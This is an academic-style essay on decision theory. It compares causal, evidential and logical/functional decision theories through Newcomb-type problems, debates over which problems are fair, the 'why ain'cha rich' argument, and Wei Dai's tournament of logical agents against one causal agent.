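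Skipping the question of fairness and asking which theory has the higher expected payoff is not neutral either, because an expected payoff depends on how we suppose that the agent performs each act. Schwarz points out that if we use ordinary conditional probabilities, as Ahmed does, we are only asking whether the agent conforms to EDT. Wells makes the same objection to treating the average return on one-boxing as proof that it is rational.

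Neither standard is neutral, but the causal one is easier to apply. We usually know how to hold the past fixed while varying an act, although determinism makes this difficult. To apply the choice-only standard to the bill, we have to suppose that the LDT algorithm has an output it could not have, and LDT still lacks a full account of such suppositions. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss one attempt based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs. For now, LDT's supporters can recognize clear cases of unfairness, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no simple formal criterion for telling fair problems from unfair ones.

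### Games built around one theory

Omega's rule mentions the LDT algorithm by name, but an unfair problem cannot always be recognized from its rules. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that shows why. An experimenter has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Suppose the choice is between two buttons and the copy presses the left one. Fiona also presses the left one and loses, while Carl, their CDT agent, can win by pressing the right one.

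The experimenter treats everyone who presses the left button the same way, whatever their reasons. If he replaced his rule with a sign saying that anyone who presses the left button loses, the results for all the choices already made would be the same. But Fiona would win the game with the sign by pressing the right button, while she can't win the game with the copy because the copy would press the right button too. To see why the copy makes the game unfair to her, we again have to ask what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different output.

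Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with Carl's result in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself, which he would lose. But they do not know of a principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, or whether a matching problem always exists.

Schwarz gives an example in which nobody sets out to punish anyone. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent with the same father decides against it and has a much better life.

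FDT's supporters could treat this like Fiona's game and compare the man with a CDT agent whose father followed CDT. That father would have avoided the misery of having children, so the CDT agent would not exist. A causal decision theorist will find this comparison bizarre, since anyone making the decision already exists. The two sides disagree here as they do about the bill, but Schwarz's example is harder to dismiss as rigged, because the father was only trying to choose well for himself.

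### Whether unfair problems cancel out

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a blog post replying to Bentham's Bulldog, offers a reason to ignore unfair problems. If we give each unfair problem and its mirror image equal weight, they cancel out, and only the fair problems are left to separate the theories. For example, someone could give a million dollars only to CDT agents, but someone else could give a million only to FDT agents. The same applies to problems that involve deception. Suppose a trickster simulates the agent in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, without telling the simulated agent what is really going on. He gives the real agent a million if the simulated one takes both boxes, and lets the real agent take a further $1,000 either way. CDT agents get $1,001,000 and FDT agents get $1,000. If he instead gives the million when the simulated agent takes one box, the amounts are reversed.

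This explains why a list of contrived defeats proves little. But the explanation assumes that agents are equally likely to meet a problem and its mirror image, and whether they are depends on the world they live in. An agent surrounded by copies of herself, for example, will often meet problems that single out her own algorithm.

It is also unclear what counts as a mirror image. Suppose Omega bombs an orphanage if the *CDT* algorithm's output is to pick up the bill. CDT does output this, so the orphanage is in ruins. A CDT agent and an LDT agent who walk past will both pick up the bill and gain $20. A supporter of LDT will say that CDT's recommendation caused the bombing, which outweighs the $20 that the LDT agent lost in the original problem. A causal decision theorist will say that the two agents did equally well this time, so nothing offsets that $20. The two theorists would have to agree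 about counterfactuals before they could agree that the problems cancel out.

In a comment on the post, a reader proposes a different definition, under which Newcomb's problem is unfair because the predictor penalizes anyone who does what would be most useful at the time. The reader judges an act's usefulness by what it causes. This definition is no more neutral than the one it would replace, since one-boxers deny that this is the right way to evaluate an option.

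### Agent simulates predictor

So far we have assumed that the predictor can work out what any agent will choose. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, discussed on LessWrong since at least 2011, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's whole calculation and learn the prediction before choosing. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent in general terms.

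This extra power can make the agent poorer:

1. The agent works out the prediction, which it then treats as settled.
2. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
3. The predictor can foresee this without a full simulation, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A weaker agent that couldn't calculate the prediction, and that predictably took one box, would have received the million.

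One reason to call the problem unfair is that the payoff can depend on how complicated an agent's algorithm is. Two agents might both take one box, but the predictor might be able to establish this about only one of them. But people often deal with others who know them only roughly, and an agent that handles these situations badly has a weakness. If we define fair problems to exclude this one, we may only be excusing a failure that a better theory would avoid. The charge of unfairness is also weaker if the predictor can learn from the agent's behavior in many earlier rounds, because the prediction may then depend on the agent's policy rather than the details of its code.

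*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses formal models of the problem and raises the question of whether the agent is making a mistake at all. The agent can prove that it would get nothing by taking one box, but it can't prove that it would get the million. It also doesn't know that the predictor's formal system is consistent, so perhaps it should take both boxes. This asymmetry in what the agent can prove is still worrying for LDT, because it leads to the same answer that a CDT agent gives by holding the prediction fixed.

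### The ultimatum game against an LDT agent

Bargaining also raises the question of fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* considers players who can predict each other. A CDT responder accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer offers her $1. An LDT responder predictably rejects anything below $9, so a CDT proposer offers her $9. The game is choice-only, because any responder with the same policy would get the same offer. It fails the equal-circumstances standard, because when the responders choose, the LDT responder has an offer of $9 and the CDT responder has an offer of $1.

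In a symmetrical variant, each player names a whole number of dollars, at least 1. Both get what they named if the total is at most $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* considers how different players would do against an LDT agent. A CDT agent gets $1, because the LDT agent names $9 and the CDT agent settles for what is left. Another LDT agent can expect at most $5, since the players are alike and have at most $10 between them. But a rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9, because the LDT agent can do no better than name $1.

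The post generalizes this into a proof that no player, X, does best in every problem. Consider how X plays against the rock:

- If X always names $1, then the rock gets $9 from X, while X can expect at most $5 against a copy of itself. The rock is the better player of the game against X.
- If X sometimes names more than $1, it sometimes gets nothing and averages less than $1. A player that always named $1 would do better against the rock.

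If an LDT agent gave in to every rock with "$9" painted on it, people would paint "$9" on rocks and send them to play, so the agent has a reason not to. Arbital reports Yudkowsky's suggestion that, in the ordinary ultimatum game, a responder who considers $5 fair should accept a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. A proposer who demands $9 and offers $1 would then succeed about 55 percent of the time and average about $4.97. That is slightly less than he would get by offering $5, so he has no incentive to make greedy demands. But Arbital adds that the responder should treat a natural feature of the environment differently from a robot that someone designed, since it makes no sense to turn down a harvest because the field yielded an "unfair" amount of grain.

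If an LDT agent gives in to natural rocks but resists designed ones, two players can make the same demand and get different results. One commenter therefore objected that the game is outside the fair class. The post's author replied that if playing against an LDT agent is unfair, perhaps LDT should not count as a "fair agent", and argued that anyone considering a theory should want to know how its followers do against one another.

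The reply does not make the game fair, but it shows that the class of fair problems may exclude much of ordinary life. LDT agents respond to how other agents decide, so a world with many LDT agents will contain many problems that are not choice-only. The tournament in which a lone CDT agent beats many LDT agents raises the same worry.

### How the problems divide

When CDT and LDT recommend different acts in these problems, comparing their average results never meets both standards, at least if we read the choice-only standard as LDT's supporters do. This is because the theories disagree when something the agent does not cause, such as a prediction, depends on what her decision procedure recommends. If it depends in the same way on whatever procedure each agent uses, agents who choose differently will tend to face different facts, and causal decision theorists will call the comparison unfair.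 If it depends on one particular procedure, everyone faces the same facts, but LDT's supporters will say the problem singles out agents who use that procedure.

| Problem | Choice-only, as LDT's supporters read it | Equal circumstances | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check or invoice, by coin toss | Fair | Fair | CDT and LDT agree |
| Newcomb's problem | Fair | Unfair | LDT agent |
| Each agent against her own twin | Fair | Unfair | LDT agent |
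| Responding to a proposer who predicts you | Fair | Unfair | LDT agent |
| $20 bill and the orphanage | Unfair | Fair | CDT agent |
| Acting differently from Fiona's copy | Unfair | Fair | CDT agent |
| Having children, with an FDT father | Unfair | Fair | CDT agent |
| $10 for choosing alphabetically | Unfair | Unfair | Alphabetical agent |
| Naming a sum against an LDT agent that gives in only to natural rocks | Unfair | Unfair | Natural $9 rock |
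| Agent simulates predictor | Disputed | Unfair | Weaker agent that one-boxes |

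## Does the poverty of two-boxers count against them?

Newcomb's problem is fair on one standard and unfair on the other. One-boxers have often tried to avoid that dispute by pointing out that they end up richer. Lewis reported in 1981 that they taunted two-boxers with "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls the argument behind the taunt probably the most popular one against CDT.

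### The argument in premises

Weatherson quotes a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave in 2012. They point out that one-boxers win more on average and that everyone can see this in advance, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. With its assumptions written out, the argument runs:

1. One-boxers end up richer, on average, than two-boxers.
2. The agent can foresee this when she chooses.
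3. One-boxers and two-boxers face the same decision, so it is fair to compare their winnings.
4. When people face the same decision, the rational option is the one whose takers foreseeably end up richest on average.
5. Therefore it is rational to take one box, and CDT gives bad advice.

Nobody in the debate disputes the first two premises, since two-boxers can work out the averages as well as anyone.

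Wells thinks the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers do not. To resist the argument, a causal decision theorist needs a better explanation of why two-boxers are poor.

### The opportunity defence

Lewis argues that two-boxers are poor because they "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". Nearly every two-boxer finds the opaque box empty, so she could have had $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. Nearly every one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 but took only $1,000,000.

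Gibbard and Harper had drawn the same conclusion in 1978, that if someone predicts behavior well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward. James Joyce defended two-boxing in similar terms in 1999. Ahmed calls this reply, which rejects the third premise, the opportunity defence.

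Wells supports the defense with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but the person who fills them looks at the agent's eyes instead of predicting her choice. He puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that her eyes are blue, and nothing otherwise. Every month, Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue makes $1,000,000 in a typical month and Green makes $1,000, yet Blue chooses badly, because she leaves $1,000 behind each time. Even EDT recommends two-boxing here if the agent knows the color of her own eyes, since her choice is then no evidence of their color.

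Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts by scanning the brain for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On his view, this predictor pays people for having the property, just as the man in Bluecomb pays people for having blue eyes.

The cases differ, though, because Blue would still have blue eyes and find the million if she started taking both boxes, whereas a one-boxer who did the same would probably turn out to lack the neural property. A causal decision theorist regards this as one more correlation that she should not act on, but one-boxers think she should.

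FDT's supporters can give Wells the same answer that Yudkowsky and Soares gave about the alphabet game, which is that the predictor in Newcomb's problem punishes two-boxers rather than users of a particular decision procedure. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, but Green cannot earn the Bluecomb prize by acting differently.

This answers Wells only if the brain scan amounts to a model of the agent's reasoning. If it merely detects a trait that correlates with one-boxing, as nationality did for the Scots and the English, then FDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes, and its supporters need the opportunity defence too.

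The method of prediction can matter to causal decision theorists too. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a predictor with today's technology could exploit statistical patterns well enough to make CDT and EDT disagree, and that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. Near-perfect accuracy would require simulating each person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as it would be on a functionalist view of the mind, someone making the choice can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Her choice might then cause the million to be in the box, so Neal thinks CDT recommends taking only one box. Followers of CDT would get rich in this version, but they would still need the defence when the predictor is less accurate.

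### Could the two-boxer have had the million?

Ahmed attacks the opportunity defence with a type of example from the debate about free will. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people who seem responsible for what they do even though someone else has made sure that they could not do otherwise. Ahmed starts from an example of this kind and changes it in steps:

1. Jones can press a button marked O to vote for Obama or one marked M to vote for McCain. He never decides to press M unless a certain pattern has just appeared in his brain. Black has secretly implanted a chip that detects the pattern, and if it appears, Black will make Jones choose Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. It seems that he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
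2. Suppose instead that Black can watch for the pattern but cannot interfere. Jones now has an opportunity to vote for McCain.
3. Next, suppose that Black can interfere with the voting machine but not with Jones. If the pattern appears, he reprograms the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can press M, but he still cannot vote for McCain.
4. Finally, the machine pays out money instead of recording votes. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. If the pattern appears, Black reprograms the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern does not appear, and he presses O and gets $1,000.

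The last case is a Newcomb problem, with M in place of one-boxing. Pressing O always pays $1,000 more, but everyone who presses M gets the million. Jones could have pressed M, and Black had made sure that he could not do so without getting the million, just as he had made sure that Jones could not vote for McCain. Ahmed concludes that Jones could have had the million and can't claim he lacked the opportunity.

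A causal decision theorist will want to hold the past fixed. The pattern had not appeared, so Black was not going to intervene, and Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed M. But by the same reasoning, Black was not going to intervene in the first case either, so if Jones had chosen McCain, he would have voted for McCain. Ahmed accepts this, and claims only that anyone who thinks Black deprives Jones of an opportunity in the first case must give up the opportunity defence in the last.

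Anyone who keeps the defence must therefore say that Jones could have voted for McCain. This is awkward for philosophers who rely on Frankfurt's examples, but one can accept CDT without accepting those examples.

Ahmed also doubts that lacking this sort of opportunity is much of an excuse. He borrows MacAskill's moral version of Newcomb's problem, in which the opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the other contains a stick of gum. Someone who takes both boxes, finds no wish and says "I couldn't have saved them" does not sound blameless. The example is uncomfortable for two-boxers, though they can reply that if there was no wish in the box, leaving the gum would have saved nobody.

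### Whose long run?

If it isn't fair to compare two-boxers with one-boxers as they are, a causal decision theorist should be able to say what comparison would be fair. Gallow (2021) explores this in *Riches and Rationality* through a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Their predictor is 90 percent reliable.

Erica proposes that they each imagine making the decision many times over. She would average $900,000 and Chloe would average $101,000. Chloe replies that Erica's long run contains far more full boxes than hers does, so of course Erica does better in it. To state the disagreement precisely, they define the average return to option A in the long run that someone who chooses option B should expect:

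CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × V(A & K)

As before, K ranges over dependency hypotheses, and V(A & K) is the value of choosing A when K is true. P(K | B) is how often K comes up in the long run of someone who chooses B. In Newcomb's problem there are four such averages:

| | One-boxer's long run, 90% full boxes | Two-boxer's long run, 10% full boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
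| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 with the $101,000, giving each agent her own long run. Chloe wants to put both agents in the same long run, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whichever long run she uses.

Erica then reminds Chloe of another game. The predictor, who is 80 percent reliable, has put $100 behind the white door if he expected them to open the black door, and behind the black door if he expected them to open the white one. In the long run, someone who always opens the black door earns $20 per game on average, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door in those same games. By Chloe's test, opening the black door is therefore irrational. But the same reasoning applies to the white door, and they have to open one of them.

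If Chloe chooses each door half the time, she still averages $20, because the predictor usually knows which door she will pick on a given day. The money would be behind each door half the time, so it seems that every strategy would average $50, but she gets that figure only by imagining that she is unpredictable.

Another game shows why this doesn't help. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, who is 90 percent reliable, expected the player to take Y, and otherwise nothing. If Chloe takes X seven times out of eight, X contains the money 20 percent of the time, so it is also worth $20 on average and neither envelope looks better. But when she takes X, it contains the money only 10 percent of the time, so she gets an average of $10 from it. Overall she averages (1/8) × 20 + (7/8) × 10 = $11.25, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe can't say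 that she did as well as anyone could in her long run, since she would have done better by taking Y.

The idea of equal opportunities is hard to apply to these games. If Erica plays in Chloe's long run, with the money where the predictor put it for Chloe, the predictor is no longer reliable about Erica. Giving both players the same circumstances makes the predictor less reliable about at least one of them, which Erica also thinks is unfair.

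### Wealth created

Chloe therefore gives up on equalizing their opportunities. She agrees to judge each of them in her own long run, but by how much their choices earned them, not by how much they ended up with. The loss from choosing A is what the alternative would have brought in A's long run, minus what A itself brings:

CL(A) = CER(not A | A) − CER(A | A)

A negative loss is a gain. Chloe's final proposal is that when there are two options, the rational one has the lower loss.

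| Game | Option | It brings | The alternative would have brought | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| | Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Doors | Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelopes | X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| | Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

The proposal recommends two-boxing and allows either door. Chloe defends it by comparing the one-boxer to someone who inherits a fortune and invests it badly. The heir may stay richer than a good investor who started with nothing, but he is still a bad investor. In her words, "it's not long-run wealth but long-run wealth *creation*" that is a sign of rationality.

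Erica suggests measuring their earnings by how much their fortunes grew, which would give her $1,000,000 and Chloe $1,000. Chloe asks her to imagine that the predictor instead pays any million into their bank accounts the day before, without letting them check. Erica's fortune would then not grow at all when she left the $1,000 behind. Since the timing of the payment shouldn't matter, Chloe thinks they should compare what each of them has with what she would have had if she had chosen differently.

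This lets Chloe accept that riches have something to do with rationality while rejecting the fourth premise. But in the envelope game, the proposal recommends that she take X, which earns her $10 on average, while Erica collects $20 every time. Chloe answers that Erica passes up an average of $90 to get her $20. Erica isn't persuaded and has no reason to be, because she thinks she deserves credit for the millions she wins over the long run. Chloe's measure gives her no credit for them, since it holds the contents of the boxes fixed when working out what the alternative would have brought.

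### Can a predictor make EDT agents poor?

Two-boxers would be in a stronger position if they could put the same question to EDT agents. Lewis looked for a way to do this. Suppose the predictor changes sides and announces that from now on he will leave a million only for people whom he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Lewis showed that this is impossible:

- If EDT counted one-boxing as irrational, he would leave the million for one-boxers. One-boxing would then be strong evidence of the million, so EDT would recommend it.
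- If EDT counted two-boxing as irrational, he would leave the million for two-boxers, and EDT would recommend two-boxing.
- If EDT counted the options as equally good, he would never leave the million. Two-boxing would then be better by $1,000, so they would not be equally good.

An EDT agent who expects to be much richer if she takes one option will therefore think that option rational. She can never be in the position of a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, who expects to be poor if she chooses rationally. Lewis concluded with regret that one-boxers can consistently reject his explanation of their wealth, and he called this a standoff.

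Wells gets around this with a two-stage problem. He begins with a simple example of how EDT agents sometimes pay to avoid free information. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem can look inside the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking would be evidence that the predictor left the box empty. With a 90 percent reliable predictor, she would pay up to $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000 not to look. But even after paying, she is usually richer than a CDT agent, who looks and finds nothing. To show that EDT agents lose out, Wells needed a problem in which the predictor has no influence over the prize.

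### Newcomb Coin Toss

He based it on the coin toss described earlier. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Taking it for free is obviously better.

After the coin has landed, a predictor predicts whether the agent will buy the box, and sets a light by the following rule:

| | Box contains check | Box contains invoice |
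|---|---|---|
| Predicted to take it for free | On | On or off at random |
| Predicted to buy it | On or off at random | Off |

The agent may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. The light does not affect what is in the box.

Suppose first that the predictor never errs. An EDT agent who sees that the light is on treats each act as evidence about what the box contains. If she buys the box, the predictor must have expected it, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains a check. Buying is therefore certain to yield $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the predictor must have expected that instead. The light is then twice as likely to be on with a check as with an invoice, so the chance of a check is two thirds. Taking the box for free is worth (2/3) × $6,000 − (1/3) × $4,000, or about $2,667.

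If the light is off, a box taken for free would certainly contain an invoice, for a loss of $4,000. Buying the box would leave a one-third chance of a check, for an expected value of (1/3) × 3,000 − (2/3) × 7,000, or about −$3,667.

| | EDT's score for buying | EDT's score for taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An EDT agent who looks will therefore buy the box whatever she sees. She can work this out in advance, and before she looks, she agrees with everyone else that buying is a bad idea. She compares her prospects:

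- If she looks, she will buy the box. This is worth 0.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 7,000 = −$2,000.
- If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free. This is worth 0.5 × 4,000 − 0.5 × 6,000 = −$1,000.

The EDT agent pays to avoid seeing the light. A CDT agent uses the same credence in the check to evaluate both acts, so taking the box for free is worth $3,000 more to her than buying it, whatever the light shows. She therefore has no reason to avoid the light, pays nothing and makes $1,000 on average. Both agents end up taking the box for free, but the EDT agent is $2,000 poorer each time.

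(The predictor does not have to be perfect. With 99 percent reliability, EDT still recommends buying, by about $2,900 to $2,700 if the light is on. But the margin disappears at about 97 percent, whereas CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss.)

Wells has his two-boxers ask the one-boxers, "when it's fair, why ya poor?" A coin determined what was in the box, so nobody can say that CDT agents had better luck or better opportunities.

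Defenders of EDT can reply that its followers lose only because they cannot bind themselves. If an EDT agent could commit herself at the start to looking and then taking the box for free, she would, and she would do as well as anyone. Wells answers that CDT agents in this problem cannot bind themselves either and still do better, so this inability can't explain the difference.

### Ahmed's answer to Wells

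In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents with the same opportunities. He identifies four possible problems in Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each, though the EDT agents usually have better opportunities. He also presents another case in which, he argues, CDT agents do worse despite having equal opportunities.

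Part of his case, as Weatherson reports it, is that the two agents are in different positions when they decide whether to pay the fee. The EDT agent expects to follow EDT when she sees the light, and the CDT agent expects to follow CDT. A CDT agent who expected to become an EDT agent before the second stage would also pay. Judging by the numbers above, the comparison might give a different result for each stage taken alone. Among people who have seen that the light is on, those who buy the box average more than those who take it for free ($3,000 against $2,667), but all the buyers had a check in the box.

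This weakens Wells's example, but Weatherson points out that it also threatens the argument Ahmed wants to defend. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows she follows CDT expects the opaque box to be empty, and one who knows she follows EDT expects it to be full. If different expectations about one's own behavior make a comparison unfair, the original comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers is unfair too. Ahmed could say that undecided agents have the same evidence in Newcomb's problem. But then they must be uncertain which theory they will follow, and it is hard to see why that uncertainty should be allowed in Newcomb's problem but not in Wells's example.

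### An argument that proves too much

Weatherson offers a game of his own in which the agents' expectations about themselves don't cause this trouble. A fair coin lands, and a player sees the result but a predictor does not. The player announces "Up" or "Down", and the predictor then guesses how the coin landed. He has correctly worked out the player's strategy in advance, including what she would announce after each result. Her payoffs are:

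| Coin | She announces | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, an EDT agent reasons that if she announces Up, the predictor expected her to announce Up after either result. He learns nothing from the announcement and has to guess at random, so she averages 34. If she announces Down, he expected her to do so after tails, so he correctly guesses tails and she gets 44. She therefore announces Down.

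Weatherson compares her with a follower of the causal theory that Gallow defends, which is also Chloe's final proposal. If the predictor expected Up, the follower gets 34 from Up and would have got 22 from Down. If he expected Down, she gets 44 from Down and would have got 40 from Up. When the prediction is correct, she gets 12 more than the alternative by choosing Up but only 4 more by choosing Down, so she announces Up.

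The EDT agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Her announcements reveal how the coin landed, so she never gets the 400. Gallow's agent always announces Up, so the predictor can't infer the result of the coin toss from her announcement. She averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. By the reasoning of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, EDT should be rejected.

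Weatherson doesn't think it should be, or at least not for this reason. Suppose the prize of 400 were only 50. Both agents would make the same announcements as before, but Gallow's agent would now average 39.5 and the EDT agent would still average 42. Which agent is richer therefore depends on a prize that is only available after heads, but they disagree only about what to do after tails, when neither theory takes that prize into account.

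So the fourth premise favors EDT in some problems and a causal theory in others, which means EDT's supporters can't consistently rely on it. Weatherson does not extend this conclusion to theories like the one Levinstein and Soares defend. An LDT agent chooses her whole strategy at once, so she would take the size of the prize into account and do well in both versions of the game. He thinks there are other good arguments against such theories, especially in cases where a usually reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

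### Which decisions count as the same

Schwarz, in a blog post on Ahmed's book about EDT, traces the dispute to the third premise. He imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from an excellent menu and supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but nobody would call this evidence for CDT, because the guests did not face the same decision. It is much less clear when two people do face the same decision, and the three theories suggest different answers:

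- Ahmed counts two decisions as the same only if the agents have the same information when they choose. One-boxers then do better than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.
- Schwarz counts them as the same only if all the relevant facts outside the agents' control are the same, including what is in the opaque box. Two-boxers then do better, by $1,000.
- Supporters of FDT sometimes count decisions as the same even if the agents see different things. When both boxes are transparent, they compare an FDT agent who sees a million with a CDT agent who sees an empty box.

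A betting problem devised by Frank Arntzenius shows how much this matters. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win. An EDT agent would rather win $2 than $1, and would rather lose $1 than $2, so she bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor tells her. She loses an average of 70 cents per game. Someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents per game, and Arntzenius thought that CDT agents would do this.

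If we count decisions Ahmed's way, Arntzenius's argument against EDT fails. Among people who learn they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, and the same is true among people who learn they will lose. Wells agrees that the argument fails, and adds that a thoughtful CDT agent would not always bet on the Yankees. If she learned that she was going to lose and expected to bet on the Yankees, she would conclude that the Yankees were going to lose and want to switch to the Red Sox.

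Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his way of counting decisions without assuming something his opponents deny, and he thinks Ahmed and FDT's supporters are in the same position. Other philosophers reach the same verdict by a slightly different argument and call the dispute a deadlock. They suggest that a comparison is fair only if the agents' circumstances are the same except for their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. Everyone can accept this, but only because it leaves open what "make a difference" means. If it means causing something, the contents of the opaque box must be the same for both agents, but if being evidence for something is enough, the contents may differ.

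The parties therefore part ways at different premises:

| | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Joyce, Wells, Schwarz | Third | Two-boxers rarely have a million in front of them |
| Chloe, in Gallow's dialogue | Fourth | Rational people create more wealth, but may end up with less |
| Weatherson | Fourth | It favors different theories in different problems |
| Ahmed | Neither | Agents with the same information face the same decision |
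| Yudkowsky and Soares | Neither, if the predictor models the agent's reasoning | Anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box |

The deadlock concerns the third premise, so resolving it would not answer Weatherson's objection to the fourth. Even if everyone agreed that one-boxers and two-boxers face the same decision, an EDT supporter would still have to explain why average winnings count in Newcomb's problem but not in the game with the coin.

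## One causal agent among ninety-nine logical agents

Most problems used to compare winnings leave CDT agents poorer than LDT agents. Wei Dai looked for one that does the reverse, and in August 2009 he found the three-player game in which a submitted CDT program earns 6 and a timeless program earns 5. A later version, a tournament with a hundred players, is still the best-known case of a CDT agent doing better than LDT agents.

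### What Wei Dai's game was meant to test

Dai posted the game as a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where Yudkowsky had claimed that his theory is "reflectively consistent" on what is essentially the class of choice-only problems. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would keep its decision theory when given the chance to rewrite its own program. CDT agents often fail this test, since they are willing to commit themselves in advance to one-boxing.

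Omega builds the two timeless AIs in the game, and they read your program's code before they play. They cooperate because each may be facing the other, and a CDT program exploits this by defecting. Dai concluded that you should submit a CDT program even if you follow timeless decision theory yourself. Because the AIs read your code, your choice of program affects them causally, so CDT and timeless decision theory evaluate that choice in the same way. He then imagined that you play in person and can rewrite yourself first. Omega's AIs cannot rewrite themselves, so your decision to do so is no evidence of what they will do. With enough at stake, a timeless agent would therefore turn itself into an agent that defects, so it would not be reflectively consistent.

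Yudkowsky called the game an interesting dilemma, though he suggested that it might be outside his class. He also found it odd that the other two players run timeless decision theory if everyone should submit a CDT program, and the only explanation is that Omega put them there. He thought that an agent might be helped to get away with defecting by belonging to a small group whose choices vary together but not with everyone else's. Few of the members' opponents would then defect too, whereas most would if the group were large. However, nobody can leave a large group by deciding to be different, because the other members would make the same decision for the same reason.

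Later in the discussion, Yudkowsky compared the submitted program to a piece of cardboard with "D" for "defect" written on it. He argued that the cardboard may beat the timeless AIs, but that doesn't make it more rational than they are. He realized that this comparison could be turned against him, because a piece of cardboard with "take only the opaque box" written on it beats a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, and he did count that against CDT. He answered that someone has to decide what to write on the cardboard. A person who writes "D" has already worked out how the timeless AIs will respond, so they haven't really used CDT to choose.

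The participants disagreed about whether this solved the problem. In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post about updateless decision theory (UDT), one participant put the game first on a list of open problems and another asked why anyone still considered it open. Yudkowsky wrote the tournament version for Arbital in July 2016. In 2023 Dai listed the puzzle in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* among several problems that he thought nobody had definitively solved. He also reported in a late reply under *Another attempt to explain UDT* that Yudkowsky had come to think it might be a real issue.

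### The tournament

Ninety-nine LDT agents and one CDT agent play a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each agent plays the 99 others once. They all know how many agents of each kind there are, but they can't tell which kind they are facing, and they learn no results until the end.

The LDT agents are in lockstep, meaning that their choices are bound to match because they run the same decision procedure on the same problem. An LDT agent therefore compares two tournaments:

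- If her procedure recommends cooperating, she gets 2 from each of the 98 other LDT agents and nothing from the CDT agent, for a total of 196.
- If it recommends defecting, she gets 1 from everyone, for a total of 99.

She cooperates, and so do the other LDT agents. The CDT agent holds the other players' choices fixed, so whatever they do, she gains 1 in each game by defecting. If she expects the LDT agents to cooperate, defecting scores 297 and cooperating scores 198.

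| | If the LDT agents cooperate | If the LDT agents defect |
|---|---|---|
| Each LDT agent gets | 196 | 99 |
| The CDT agent gets | 297 | 99 |

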